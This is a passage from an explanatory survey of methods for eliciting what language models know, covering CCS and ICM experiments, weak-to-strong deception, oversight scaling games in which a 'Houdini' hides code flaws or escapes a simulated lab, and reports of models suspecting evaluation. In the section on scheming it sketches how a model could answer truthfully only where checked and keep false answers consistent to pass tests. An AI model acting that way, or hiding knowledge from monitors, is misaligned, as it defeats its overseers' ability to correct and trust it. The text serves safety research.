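The second theorem shows how to turn any existing probe into a probe for any other rule. Wherever the probe and the rule disagree, both of the probe's probabilities are subtracted from one. For example, 0.9 for the "yes" text and 0.2 for the "no" text become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays the same because the old sum, 1.1, and the new sum, 0.9, are equally far from one. The confidence loss also stays the same if it is corrected to treat probabilities near one like probabilities near zero.

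The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A CCS probe is linear, and a network may well have no direction that corresponds to an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three language models with 11 to 70 billion parameters. They tested CCS and two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most, and k-means sorts the pairs into two clusters.

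The simplest experiment added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, the methods usually told favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. With them, accuracy on the largest model fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. PCA and k-means had separated the prompts by the added word, and so had CCS from many of its 50 random starting points. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations still contained information about whether each review was favourable.

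To test a more realistic distraction than "Banana", the next prompts introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her verdict on each review at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. A probe that does this may be tracking Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only register whether the word in her verdict matches the word at the end of the prompt.

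A third experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question, and it came closest to testing a simulated belief. The prompt contained examples of Alice classifying texts by topic. She misclassified texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but classified the others correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, so the results were less consistent than in the other experiments.

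CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA makes no use of consistency, Farquhar and colleagues think that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and little from its loss. They also expect more elaborate consistency tests to have trouble telling the model's own knowledge from another person's beliefs, because those beliefs are consistent too. Collin Burns had suggested that a network might have only a few truth-like features, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a network predict text from the internet.

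A probe that finds a simulated person's beliefs has the same fault as a human simulator, and a low CCS loss doesn't reveal it. This weakens the case for reading activations as a way round the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour.

### Does mutual predictability narrow the choice?

Wen and colleagues accept the criticism of CCS and write that ICM addresses it by adding mutual predictability, which is partly right. A model can't easily predict labels that depend on the number of letters, so ICM gives them a low score. The model's predictions also draw on what it has learned about words such as "correct" and "harmless", which CCS doesn't use.

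But a model could easily learn to predict labels that follow "Banana" and "Shed". Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that helps to show when this would matter. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

When the model predicts each label only from the ones before it, an unexpected rule is penalised while the model is still learning it. ICM predicts each label from all the others, so the model has always seen other labels that follow the rule.

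An invented example with 100 reviews shows the difference. Suppose the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, so the correct labels score −5.1 on either measure. Suppose also that it gives labels following the "Banana" rule 0.5 for the first 20 reviews and 0.98 after it has learned the rule. Their joint score is −15.5, well below −5.1. On ICM's measure, every "Banana" label gets 0.98 and the total is −2.0, so the wrong labels score higher than the correct ones. With 1,000 reviews they score higher on both measures, because the higher probabilities on later reviews outweigh the low ones on the first 20.

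ICM might still find the correct labels, because its search starts with few examples and gives each new one the label the model predicts. The early labels will tend to follow the task description, and the search may never come across the "Banana" rule. If so, the search protects ICM from wrong labels more than the score does. Some philosophers have a similar worry about reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. They worry that it is circular to let beliefs support one another.

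Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining provides the missing supervision. They prove that, among methods that favour labels to which a given model assigns high probability, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model that most closely matches the process generating the true answers. In practice, this is the pretrained model. The theorem assumes that some correct labels are available, and extending it to the case with none relies on a conjecture. The theorem also implies that coherence will be misleading where pretraining is. If most of the text a model was trained on repeats a mistake, the model may assign higher probability to the mistaken labels.

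ICM failed in the opposite way in the poem experiment of Wen and colleagues, where it did no better than chance at finding a preference for poems that mention the sun. Labels that always favour the word "sun" would be consistent and highly predictable, but nothing in a request for the better poem suggests them. Because the search follows the model's expectations, it is unlikely to find "Banana", but it also won't find an unusual preference.

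No method could infer a preference that nobody has stated, so this failure is understandable. Stating the preference in the prompt works only if the method then follows the prompt, which it often doesn't.

### Three difficulties that benchmarks leave out

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models to test three difficulties: salient features, one-sided training sets and unanswerable questions. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for most of the tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model for the unanswerable questions, and both for judging computer commands.

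Every method used unlabelled examples of the real task, labelled examples of a much easier one, or both. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. Some methods used prompting, including few-shot bootstrapping, and the others were linear probes: CCS, PCA and a probe trained only on the easy task. The team used ground-truth labels to decide whether high or low scores from each unsupervised probe meant "true", so the results are, if anything, too favourable to those probes.

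#### Salient features

In one dataset, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem and had to pick the right one. Canavan and colleagues then added a remark that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to a random solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient than the other two distractions. It is also the most worrying of the three, because a human simulator would follow it.

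The second dataset consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, where political leaning is a naturally occurring distraction. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning, as intended. The labels from all methods except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning when the question was whether the statement was factually correct.

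A third dataset contained comments from a news site, and the task in the prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit. Nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, while the PCA ensembles, which were the exception on the other dataset, failed. Each of these two methods therefore avoided the wrong feature on one dataset but matched it on the other.

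These results are evidence against the idea that mutual predictability solves the identification problem. Bootstrapping tends to produce labels that predict one another, and it still labelled the political statements by something other than truth. But bootstrapping lacks ICM's search, and the study did not test ICM.

#### Training sets with almost no bad examples

A bank looking for malicious programs can collect plenty of unlabelled programs, but almost all of them will be safe. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to do another task. Safe sequences made up 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the unlabelled training sets.

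They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.75, the method gets one comparison in four wrong, which would make it a poor safeguard.

When 99 or 100 per cent of the commands in the training set were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. That probe isn't trained on the commands, so the share of safe ones can't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had scored 0.75 with a balanced training set.

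The 0.87 is harder to interpret because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting the weaker model's style. Every other method had the same extra clue available and still did badly. Many did badly even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to salient features such as length.

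CCS is likely to work poorly on one-sided data because its normalisation step removes the average difference between the "yes" and "no" texts. If every training example is safe, every text that answers "yes, this is suspicious" is false and every "no" text is true. Removing the average difference between "yes" and "no" then also removes much of the difference between true and false.

As the argument about averages predicts, CCS and PCA did significantly worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But when all the examples were incorrect, both did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, because the argument applies equally to both cases. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look, which would leave the probe something to learn from, but the researchers did not test this.

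#### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between. To check this, Canavan and colleagues calculated relative confidence, which is half the variance of the maths scores divided by the variance of an equal mixture of maths and political scores. Relative confidence is 100 per cent if the maths scores are split equally between +1 and −1 and every political claim gets 0. It falls to 50 per cent if the political claims are also split equally between +1 and −1.

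Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The methods were roughly as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues explain that some purely unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics, a coherent but useless distinction. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct, so a user who saw only the scores would have taken those answers for facts.

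The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and a method would be less likely to learn the difference between two subjects if the data covered only one. Overconfidence is harder to dismiss. If a user's request was vague, there may be no definite answer to whether a program "does what the user wanted", and a confident label would hide that ambiguity.

#### What ensembles and hybrids repaired

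Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. They took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and added them to an ensemble one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. The other was to use the easy labelled task to steer an unsupervised method, either by training one probe on both objectives or by giving more weight to the probes that did well on the easy task. With this weighting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counted about twenty times as much as one with 0.6.

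The remedies sometimes helped, most clearly when the PCA ensembles avoided following political leaning, but none worked reliably across the three difficulties. Voting among probes can't help if most of them follow the same wrong feature, and number comparisons may be little help in finding the right feature for judging computer commands. For example, an ensemble weighted by the easy task ranked the maths solutions less well in the mixed dataset.

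The study covers only prompting and linear probes, not fine-tuning methods or weak-to-strong training. Weak labels would give at least some information about which feature people want, so weak-to-strong students might avoid some of these failures. But the confidence loss resembles the CCS objective, and it could strengthen a salient mistake once the student had made it.

Canavan and colleagues warn that people wouldn't notice such failures in real use, for example if they relied on unsupervised elicitation to catch an AI breaking the law in ways they would miss themselves.

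### Do students misbehave where supervisors can't see?

Weak-to-strong training has a version of this problem. A supervisor's labels show the student what to do on cases the supervisor understands, but give little or no reliable guidance on other cases. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student would behave well on the cases its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. They call this behaviour weak-to-strong deception.

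Yang and colleagues trained student models to prefer harmless replies, using a weaker model's labels, and added a second objective that conflicted with this one. In one version, training rewarded the student directly for favouring harmful replies. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Some answers that had been right without the conflict became wrong with it, and the researchers examined which ones.

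For the deception score, a model "knows" a case if a copy trained on ground-truth labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. The score is the share of the losses that fall on cases the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. Ideally it would be zero, because any losses should fall on cases that the student is unsure of or where the supervisor can notice them. In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between student and supervisor widened.

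Part of that rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more cases that its supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues compared the score with the number of such cases, using GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, and found that the score grew faster. They conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive, and suggest that a student can detect the limits of its supervisor's knowledge.

The experiments don't require such deliberate behaviour. In reward modelling, the student trains on the supervisor's probabilities. Suppose the second objective lowers the student's probability for the harmless reply to 0.4. The cross-entropy then rises about 0.70 above its minimum if the supervisor's label was 0.95, but only about 0.05 if it was 0.55. The second objective will therefore override the supervisor's labels first where the supervisor's confidence is low, even if the student has no model of what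 its supervisor knows.

A later experiment also fits this simpler account. Yang and colleagues trained students only on labels that were correct and confident, so that the training data would show no trace of the supervisor's weaknesses. The deception score did not improve. But this filtering also removed all the harmlessness training on cases that the supervisor had labelled wrongly or without confidence, so nothing counteracted the second objective on those cases.

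They also compared students trained on weak labels without any conflict with students trained on golden labels, and found a similar pattern. They acknowledge that the weak labels are more often wrong on exactly these cases, so the student may simply have learned the errors. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student, as in size bootstrapping, did help, lowering the score but leaving plenty of room for improvement.

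For a developer, where a model makes errors may matter more than why. If training pushes an assistant to be agreeable as well as correct, the resulting errors will tend to occur in cases that its raters can't judge, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for similar errors without adding a conflicting objective. They measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong and the weak model was uncertain, meaning that the strong model scored the better reply below 0.25 and the weak model scored it between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained each model either by fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, and used two datasets of human preferences about safety.

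| Training of weak model, then strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The share of errors that were blind-spot errors ranged from almost none to nearly half. Blind-spot errors were more common when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, but the worst combination of weak-model and strong-model training differed between datasets. The weak model's training therefore also matters, because it determines where that model is uncertain.

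Osooli and colleagues found that the share rose with the variance of the strong model's scores (a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings). They propose this variance as an early warning, which would be convenient because measuring it takes no golden labels. But the link is partly built into the definition. The standard deviation was about 0.12 on PKU-SafeRLHF, in the first row of the table, and about 0.30 in the last row. If the PKU-SafeRLHF scores centred on 0.5, few would fall below 0.25 for any reason. A model that is confidently right would also have widely spread scores. The researchers call the evidence exploratory because it comes from eight settings and only Llama models.

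Repeated training can make blind spots worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) covers a related case, in which an automatic checker approves some of a model's answers and the model is then trained on them. Suppose the model gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong and the checker misses 30 per cent of the errors. Then six answers in a hundred are wrong but approved, and training teaches the model to repeat them. Even if the model stops making every error the checker catches, those six remain, and the checker reports no errors. The paper conjectures that these errors persist unless improvement on other cases happens to carry over to them. It also predicts that the checker will miss a larger share of errors as the model improves, because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A bank that trains each new model on programs its reviewers have approved would likewise see reported errors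 fall while the errors they miss remain.

### A model that works against elicitation

All these studies assume that the model isn't trying to defeat them. Its errors come from salient features, bad labels or conflicting objectives, and nothing in the experiments gives it a reason to hide what it knows. Canavan and colleagues say that they don't address scheming AIs, which might deliberately interfere with elicitation. Such a model could answer correctly where people can check and give false answers elsewhere, keeping them consistent and predictable enough to pass a coherence test. It could also treat a few easy questions as a sign that it was being tested, which would undermine easy-to-hard generalisation. Probes might be harder to fool because they don't rely on the model's outputs, but they would still have to distinguish its knowledge from everything else it represents. Good results with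 cooperative models are weak evidence that the methods would work on a scheming model, because they rule out only accidental errors.

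## What evidence would show that the methods scale to superhuman models?

The experiments so far have graded models against known answers. Developers would rely on these methods for superhuman models where nobody has the answers, so they need another reason to trust the methods. Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up is probably easier than the real problem.

### Human errors, leaked answers and a missing ceiling

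In the experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", small models supervised larger ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. With human supervisors, larger students might copy more, because a model trained on human writing may find human errors easier to copy than a small model's. The paper calls this difference imitation saliency.

The other difference between these experiments and the superhuman case is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text very probably contained science questions like those in SciQ, and much other writing by people who could do the tasks, so the student only had to work out which kind of familiar answer to give. A superhuman model might have learned things that no one has ever written down, for example through reinforcement learning, and these could be harder to elicit. This was a worry about the future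 in 2023, but models now prove theorems that no mathematician had proved. Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because prompts work best for tasks the model has often seen. If so, results from few-shot bootstrapping may be a poorer guide to performance on superhuman tasks than results from methods that train the model.

PGR also can't be measured on a task that no one can judge, because there are no golden labels with which to train the ceiling model or grade the student. Burns and colleagues accept this and use golden labels only for research. Even if a method has a PGR of 0.8 on datasets with answer keys, researchers could only predict its PGR on superhuman code.

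### A thousand questions and fifty false beliefs

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-no questions, and people are wrong about 50 of them. A perfect human simulator always gives the human answer, so it scores 95 per cent. A truthful model that makes random errors on 4 per cent of questions scores 96 per cent. The table shows the expected number of correct answers for these two models and two other invented ones.

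| Model | 950 questions that people get right | 50 questions that people get wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Truthful, with 4 per cent random errors | 912 | 48 | 96% |
| Truthful, with 6 per cent random errors | 893 | 47 | 94% |
| Contradicts people every time | 0 | 50 | 5% |

The simulator and the better truthful model differ by ten questions overall, which could easily happen by chance in a test of this size. A truthful model with 6 per cent random errors scores lower than the simulator, so a developer who went by overall accuracy would choose the simulator over it. On the 50 questions that people get wrong, the simulator scores 0 per cent and the truthful models score about 95 per cent.

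If the answer key also came from people, the test would be misleading. The simulator would score 100 per cent, while the better truthful model would score 91.4 per cent because its 48 corrections of human mistakes would count as errors.

Tests therefore have to concentrate on questions where human belief is false. They also need some questions where people are right, because otherwise a model that always contradicted people would get a perfect score. False beliefs are hard to find for these tests because people give up beliefs they know are false. Researchers can get round this by using supervisors who know less than the experts, by waiting until the answers are known, or by controlling what the model has learned.

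### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than non-experts at a task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts. When they are satisfied, the experts grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

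Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects, while the other had five minutes to answer each question about stories of some 5,000 words. Both groups could question a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that often made mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

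| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they did so by cross-examining it. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation, which exposed inconsistencies. The readers asked for quotations that they could look up in the story.

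But their confidence grew more than their accuracy. With the assistant, average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while accuracy rose from 57 to 75. The group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. The questions behind those wrong answers would be the interesting ones for weak-to-strong training, because a student could get them right only by contradicting a supervisor who was sure. Bowman and colleagues did not train a student on the answers.

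Their version was also small, and easier than real oversight. Each group had only four people, after the team excluded one from each who had beaten the model unaided. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. The long-term aim is for non-experts to succeed at the first attempt, with no expert feedback. If researchers revise a technique after each round of expert grading, they gradually build the experts' knowledge into it, much as the scoring server guided the AI agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods.

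More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. The system splits the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses between options or ranks them, and can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses each answer to adjust the later questions, then writes the specification. In most of the tests, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, working from a hidden description of the website. The score was the share of the hidden requirements that the final specification met.

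With GPT-5 writing the document, the score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.36 to 0.55, the 54 per cent improvement that Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract. However, Gemini's own coding tool scored 0.46 without asking the user anything, so ordinary conversation was a weak baseline. An AI judge also scored the finished websites higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.34.

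This is useful for the bank that can't say exactly what its software should do. It doesn't test the case of the 50 questions, because the simulated user always knew what it wanted and never got a fact wrong. The method helps people express what they know, but overseeing superhuman models also requires handling the gaps in that knowledge.

Sandwiching for weak-to-strong training is still mostly a proposal. Burns and colleagues suggest having people at the level of third-graders label data for the strongest models available. The closest existing result comes from the blog-post task, where human annotators did worse than the model. In a fuller test, children might label 1,000 science questions, a model would train on their labels, and scientists would grade it on the questions the children got wrong.

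If a model trained on children's answers to science questions correctly answered most of the questions the children got wrong, it would have avoided copying real human errors. That would reduce the worry about imitation saliency, the risk that a strong model learns to reproduce its supervisors' errors. Pretraining leakage would remain a worry, because the model has read plenty of science and may only have learned to answer as a scientist would. No one has written the equivalent text for questions that scientists can't answer. A failure would be more informative than a pass, because a method that can't overcome children's mistakes about known science is unlikely to overcome scientists' mistakes on questions that science hasn't settled.

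### Predicting larger gaps from smaller ones

Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers could measure how well students generalise over small gaps and extrapolate across many orders of magnitude, as engineers often do when they can't test directly. Suppose PGR is 0.60 when the student has ten times its supervisor's training compute, 0.55 at a hundred times and 0.50 at a thousand. A straight line predicts 0.45 at ten thousand. Researchers would publish that prediction before training the larger student, then check it. If several such predictions held, each over a wider gap, there would be some reason to believe the next one.

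Predicting performance gap recovered (PGR) in advance is also still a proposal. Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods, which guarded against tuning on the final test, but they did not predict their results in advance.

In their results, PGR rose with student size on the language datasets, fell in chess and stayed low in reward modelling. A trend from one task could therefore be a very poor guide to another, and no one can plot a trend for the tasks that matter most.

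Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on the amount of training data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a larger student learned from a smaller teacher on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. The student outperformed its teacher only when the data were limited. With enough data, its error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a theoretical account in which the gain is also largest at an intermediate number of labels. A trend fitted at one quantity of data could therefore fail at another, even with the same two models. Developers with many human labels might do worse than the small experiments suggest.

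Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, have made the most detailed attempt at this kind of forecasting, although they studied monitoring instead of training. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

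1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer's chance of winning is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal and 9 per cent when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The team then fitted curves relating these ratings to a model's general ability, which they took from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

Based on the curves, oversight would succeed an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 in the party game Mafia, 10.0 in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 in a simulated escape from a laboratory, if the Houdini's general ability were 400 points higher than the first Guard's. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate Guards, each overseeing the next, as in size bootstrapping. All four fall further for stronger systems. Like PGR, they depend heavily on the task.

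Extrapolation is risky because a trend can change outside the range that was measured. A model's rating in a game, for example, stays flat until the model can play at all, rises in a straight line, then flattens again once the model plays about as well as anyone can. A forecaster who had seen only the rising part would not expect the second bend. Performance gap recovered (PGR) could bend where a student's knowledge goes beyond its pretraining text, and tests with known answers may never reach that point.

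Successful predictions would justify trusting the methods across somewhat larger capability gaps between similar models on similar tasks, but they would not show that the trend holds when people replace small models as supervisors. A failed prediction would count against any plan that depends on extrapolating. The production test on Claude Sonnet 4 was an informal example of such a failure, since one of the best small-scale methods brought no measurable gain.

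### Answers that arrive later

In some fields, researchers eventually learn the answers to questions that were open when a model answered them. Mathematics is a good candidate now that models produce computer-checked proofs. Researchers could collect statements that no one has proved or refuted, ask mathematicians which they believe, and train a model on those opinions. They would then record the model's verdicts and wait for proofs or refutations. The statements that the majority turned out to be wrong about would be the equivalent of the 50 questions.

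A good score on these statements would be impressive because the test would avoid both differences that Burns and colleagues describe between their experiments and the superhuman case. The errors would be real human errors, and the answers could not have been in the pretraining text. A bad score would be ambiguous, because the model might not have known the answers either. Researchers could settle some of these cases by asking the same model for a proof. If it can prove a statement but agrees with the mathematicians that the statement is false, it can find the answer, and the method has failed to elicit it.

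One test could use a chess ending that players misjudged. For more than a century, they generally believed that two bishops could not force a win against a lone knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every position and found that the bishops usually win, although it can take more than sixty moves. Researchers could take a model that can win this ending against perfect defence, train it on the verdicts of players who hold the old belief, and then ask it whether a position is a win or a draw. Because the model is known to be able to win, its answer would show whether the training elicited that knowledge or taught it the human opinion. The chess puzzles in the original study could not show this, because small models supplied the labels instead of people.

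Forecasts of elections, prices or scientific results need more care, because a surprising outcome doesn't mean that anyone held a false belief. If forecasters give each of 1,000 events an 80 per cent chance, and that is exactly right, about 200 of the events will not happen. A perfect forecaster would also have been on the wrong side of all 200, so testing a model only on the questions that human forecasters got wrong would favour contrarians. The fair approach is to select, in advance, the questions on which the model and the forecasters disagree, and compare their accuracy on those once the results are in.

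All three designs are still proposals as tests of elicitation, and they share a weakness, which is that they cover only questions whose answers can eventually be checked. The people who ordered the bank software may never find out whether it did what they intended in every case, and success on theorems is little evidence of how a model would judge their intentions. Failure on theorems would still matter, because the right answer is unusually clear and a model has had ample opportunity to learn it.

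### Planting and removing knowledge

Researchers can also decide what the model knows. They might invent a software library and teach a model, by fine-tuning it on documents, that one of the library's functions crashes on empty files. Human reviewers would label programs using a manual that describes the function as safe. The researchers would first check that the model uses what it learned, for example by seeing whether it avoids the function in its own programs. They would then train it on the reviewers' labels and ask it which programs work.

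This exact experiment is a proposal, but Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a related one. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, trained on labelled examples without that name, could usually recover the correct answer from the activations, so the models still represented the truth while stating something else. But nobody could provide such labelled examples for a superhuman task.

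In another variant, Engels and colleagues' game with hidden flaws, one model (the Houdini) plants a flaw in a program instead of a fact in another model. The Houdini has to supply an input that triggers the flaw, which proves that the flaw exists. Stronger Houdinis succeeded more often because more of their flaws worked, but the flaws that worked were no better hidden. Engels and colleagues add that many of the flaws would be obvious to people. Planted flaws may therefore be easier to find than those that arise naturally in complicated software.

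To pass a planted-knowledge test, a method must recover a fact that its human labellers denied and that no pretraining text contained. A method that passes might still fail on ordinary knowledge. The model learns a planted fact from a small set of documents late in training, which could make the fact unusually salient, whereas it learns what makes code safe gradually, from billions of sentences. Failing the test would be strong evidence against a method if the model demonstrably used the fact in its own work.

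The opposite approach is to remove human answers from the training data. The experiment with AlexNet did this in a limited way, because the students had never seen a labelled image before fine-tuning. For language models, the full version is still a proposal. Researchers could delete every mention of Thompson's result from the pretraining text but keep the rules of chess, many games and the old books that call the ending a draw. They would let the model practise until it could win the ending, then train it on labels from people who believe the ending is a draw.

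The text would then contain the human mistake but not the correction, as would be the case with a real superhuman discovery. If the model called the ending a win, it would be reporting something it had learned for itself that contradicted every human source in its training data. If it called the ending a draw but went on to win it, that would be a clear case of a human simulator. The main obstacles are the cost of pretraining a capable model for one experiment and the difficulty of deleting every trace of the correction. A single surviving article, or a few recorded games between computers, could spoil the result.

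### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose a method passes several of these tests and the bank starts using it. The model now approves or rejects programs with no known correct answers to check its decisions against. An approval looks the same whether the program is sound or the model is predicting what a reviewer would conclude. The bank will eventually discover a crash on an empty file, but it might never discover a flaw that occasionally exposes customers' data, and it would take the absence of complaints as a sign of success. The bank could still watch for a few partial signals.

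One is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. The bank could use low confidence to choose which programs to examine more closely. But a perfectly calibrated model can still be useless on the questions that matter. If the human simulator gives all of its 1,000 answers with 95 per cent confidence and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about all 50 questions that people get wrong.

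Training on weak labels can also harm calibration. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a student that fits its teacher's labels too closely may pick up the teacher's miscalibration as well as its errors. In its experiments, higher-capacity models also tended to have larger calibration errors. Researchers can check calibration only on questions with known answers, and a model that is well calibrated on those may not be on others. The methods that were as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic illustrate this risk.

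Another signal is agreement between models that developers have elicited independently. If three truthful models make independent errors on 4 per cent of yes-no questions, all three will be wrong on the same question only about once in 16,000. But three human simulators, which answer as a human would, would also agree, including on the questions humans get wrong. Agreement is therefore evidence of truthfulness only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Most large models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* raises this concern. Developers could increase independence by using models with different pretraining data, and by eliciting one with weak labels and another without labels.

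Disagreement between the models is more useful, because if two of them give opposite answers to a yes-no question, one must be wrong. People then know which questions to check, although not which model to believe.

Disagreement with the human supervisor can help in the same way. In the example, the truthful model with 4 per cent random errors would contradict people on 86 of the 1,000 questions. The people would be wrong on 48 of these and the model on the other 38. If people had time to spend a week investigating each of the 86 disagreements, but not each of the 1,000 questions, they could in principle find 48 of their 50 mistakes. A model that never contradicted its supervisors would be suspect, since it would be indistinguishable from a human simulator.

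The amount of disagreement is harder to interpret. In the theory of Charikar and colleagues, a student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor, but only if the student can represent the truth. A student that had learned to judge code by its comments instead of its correctness would also disagree with its supervisors. And if people investigate a disagreement for a week and still can't tell whether the student or the supervisor is right, they still don't know whether the method worked.

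Burns and colleagues suggest two other checks that don't need labels. The model's answers should be consistent across many ways of asking, and eliciting them should not require large changes to the model, because the right concept should already be salient. Both checks would catch some failures, but a human simulator could pass them.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, and that assumption is becoming less safe. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of leading models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute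 had expected.

In 96 per cent of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily let that affect what it does. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic has published about the same model. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and an AI judge scored whether the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found a connection in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little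 about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, no one can work out how far to discount a good result.

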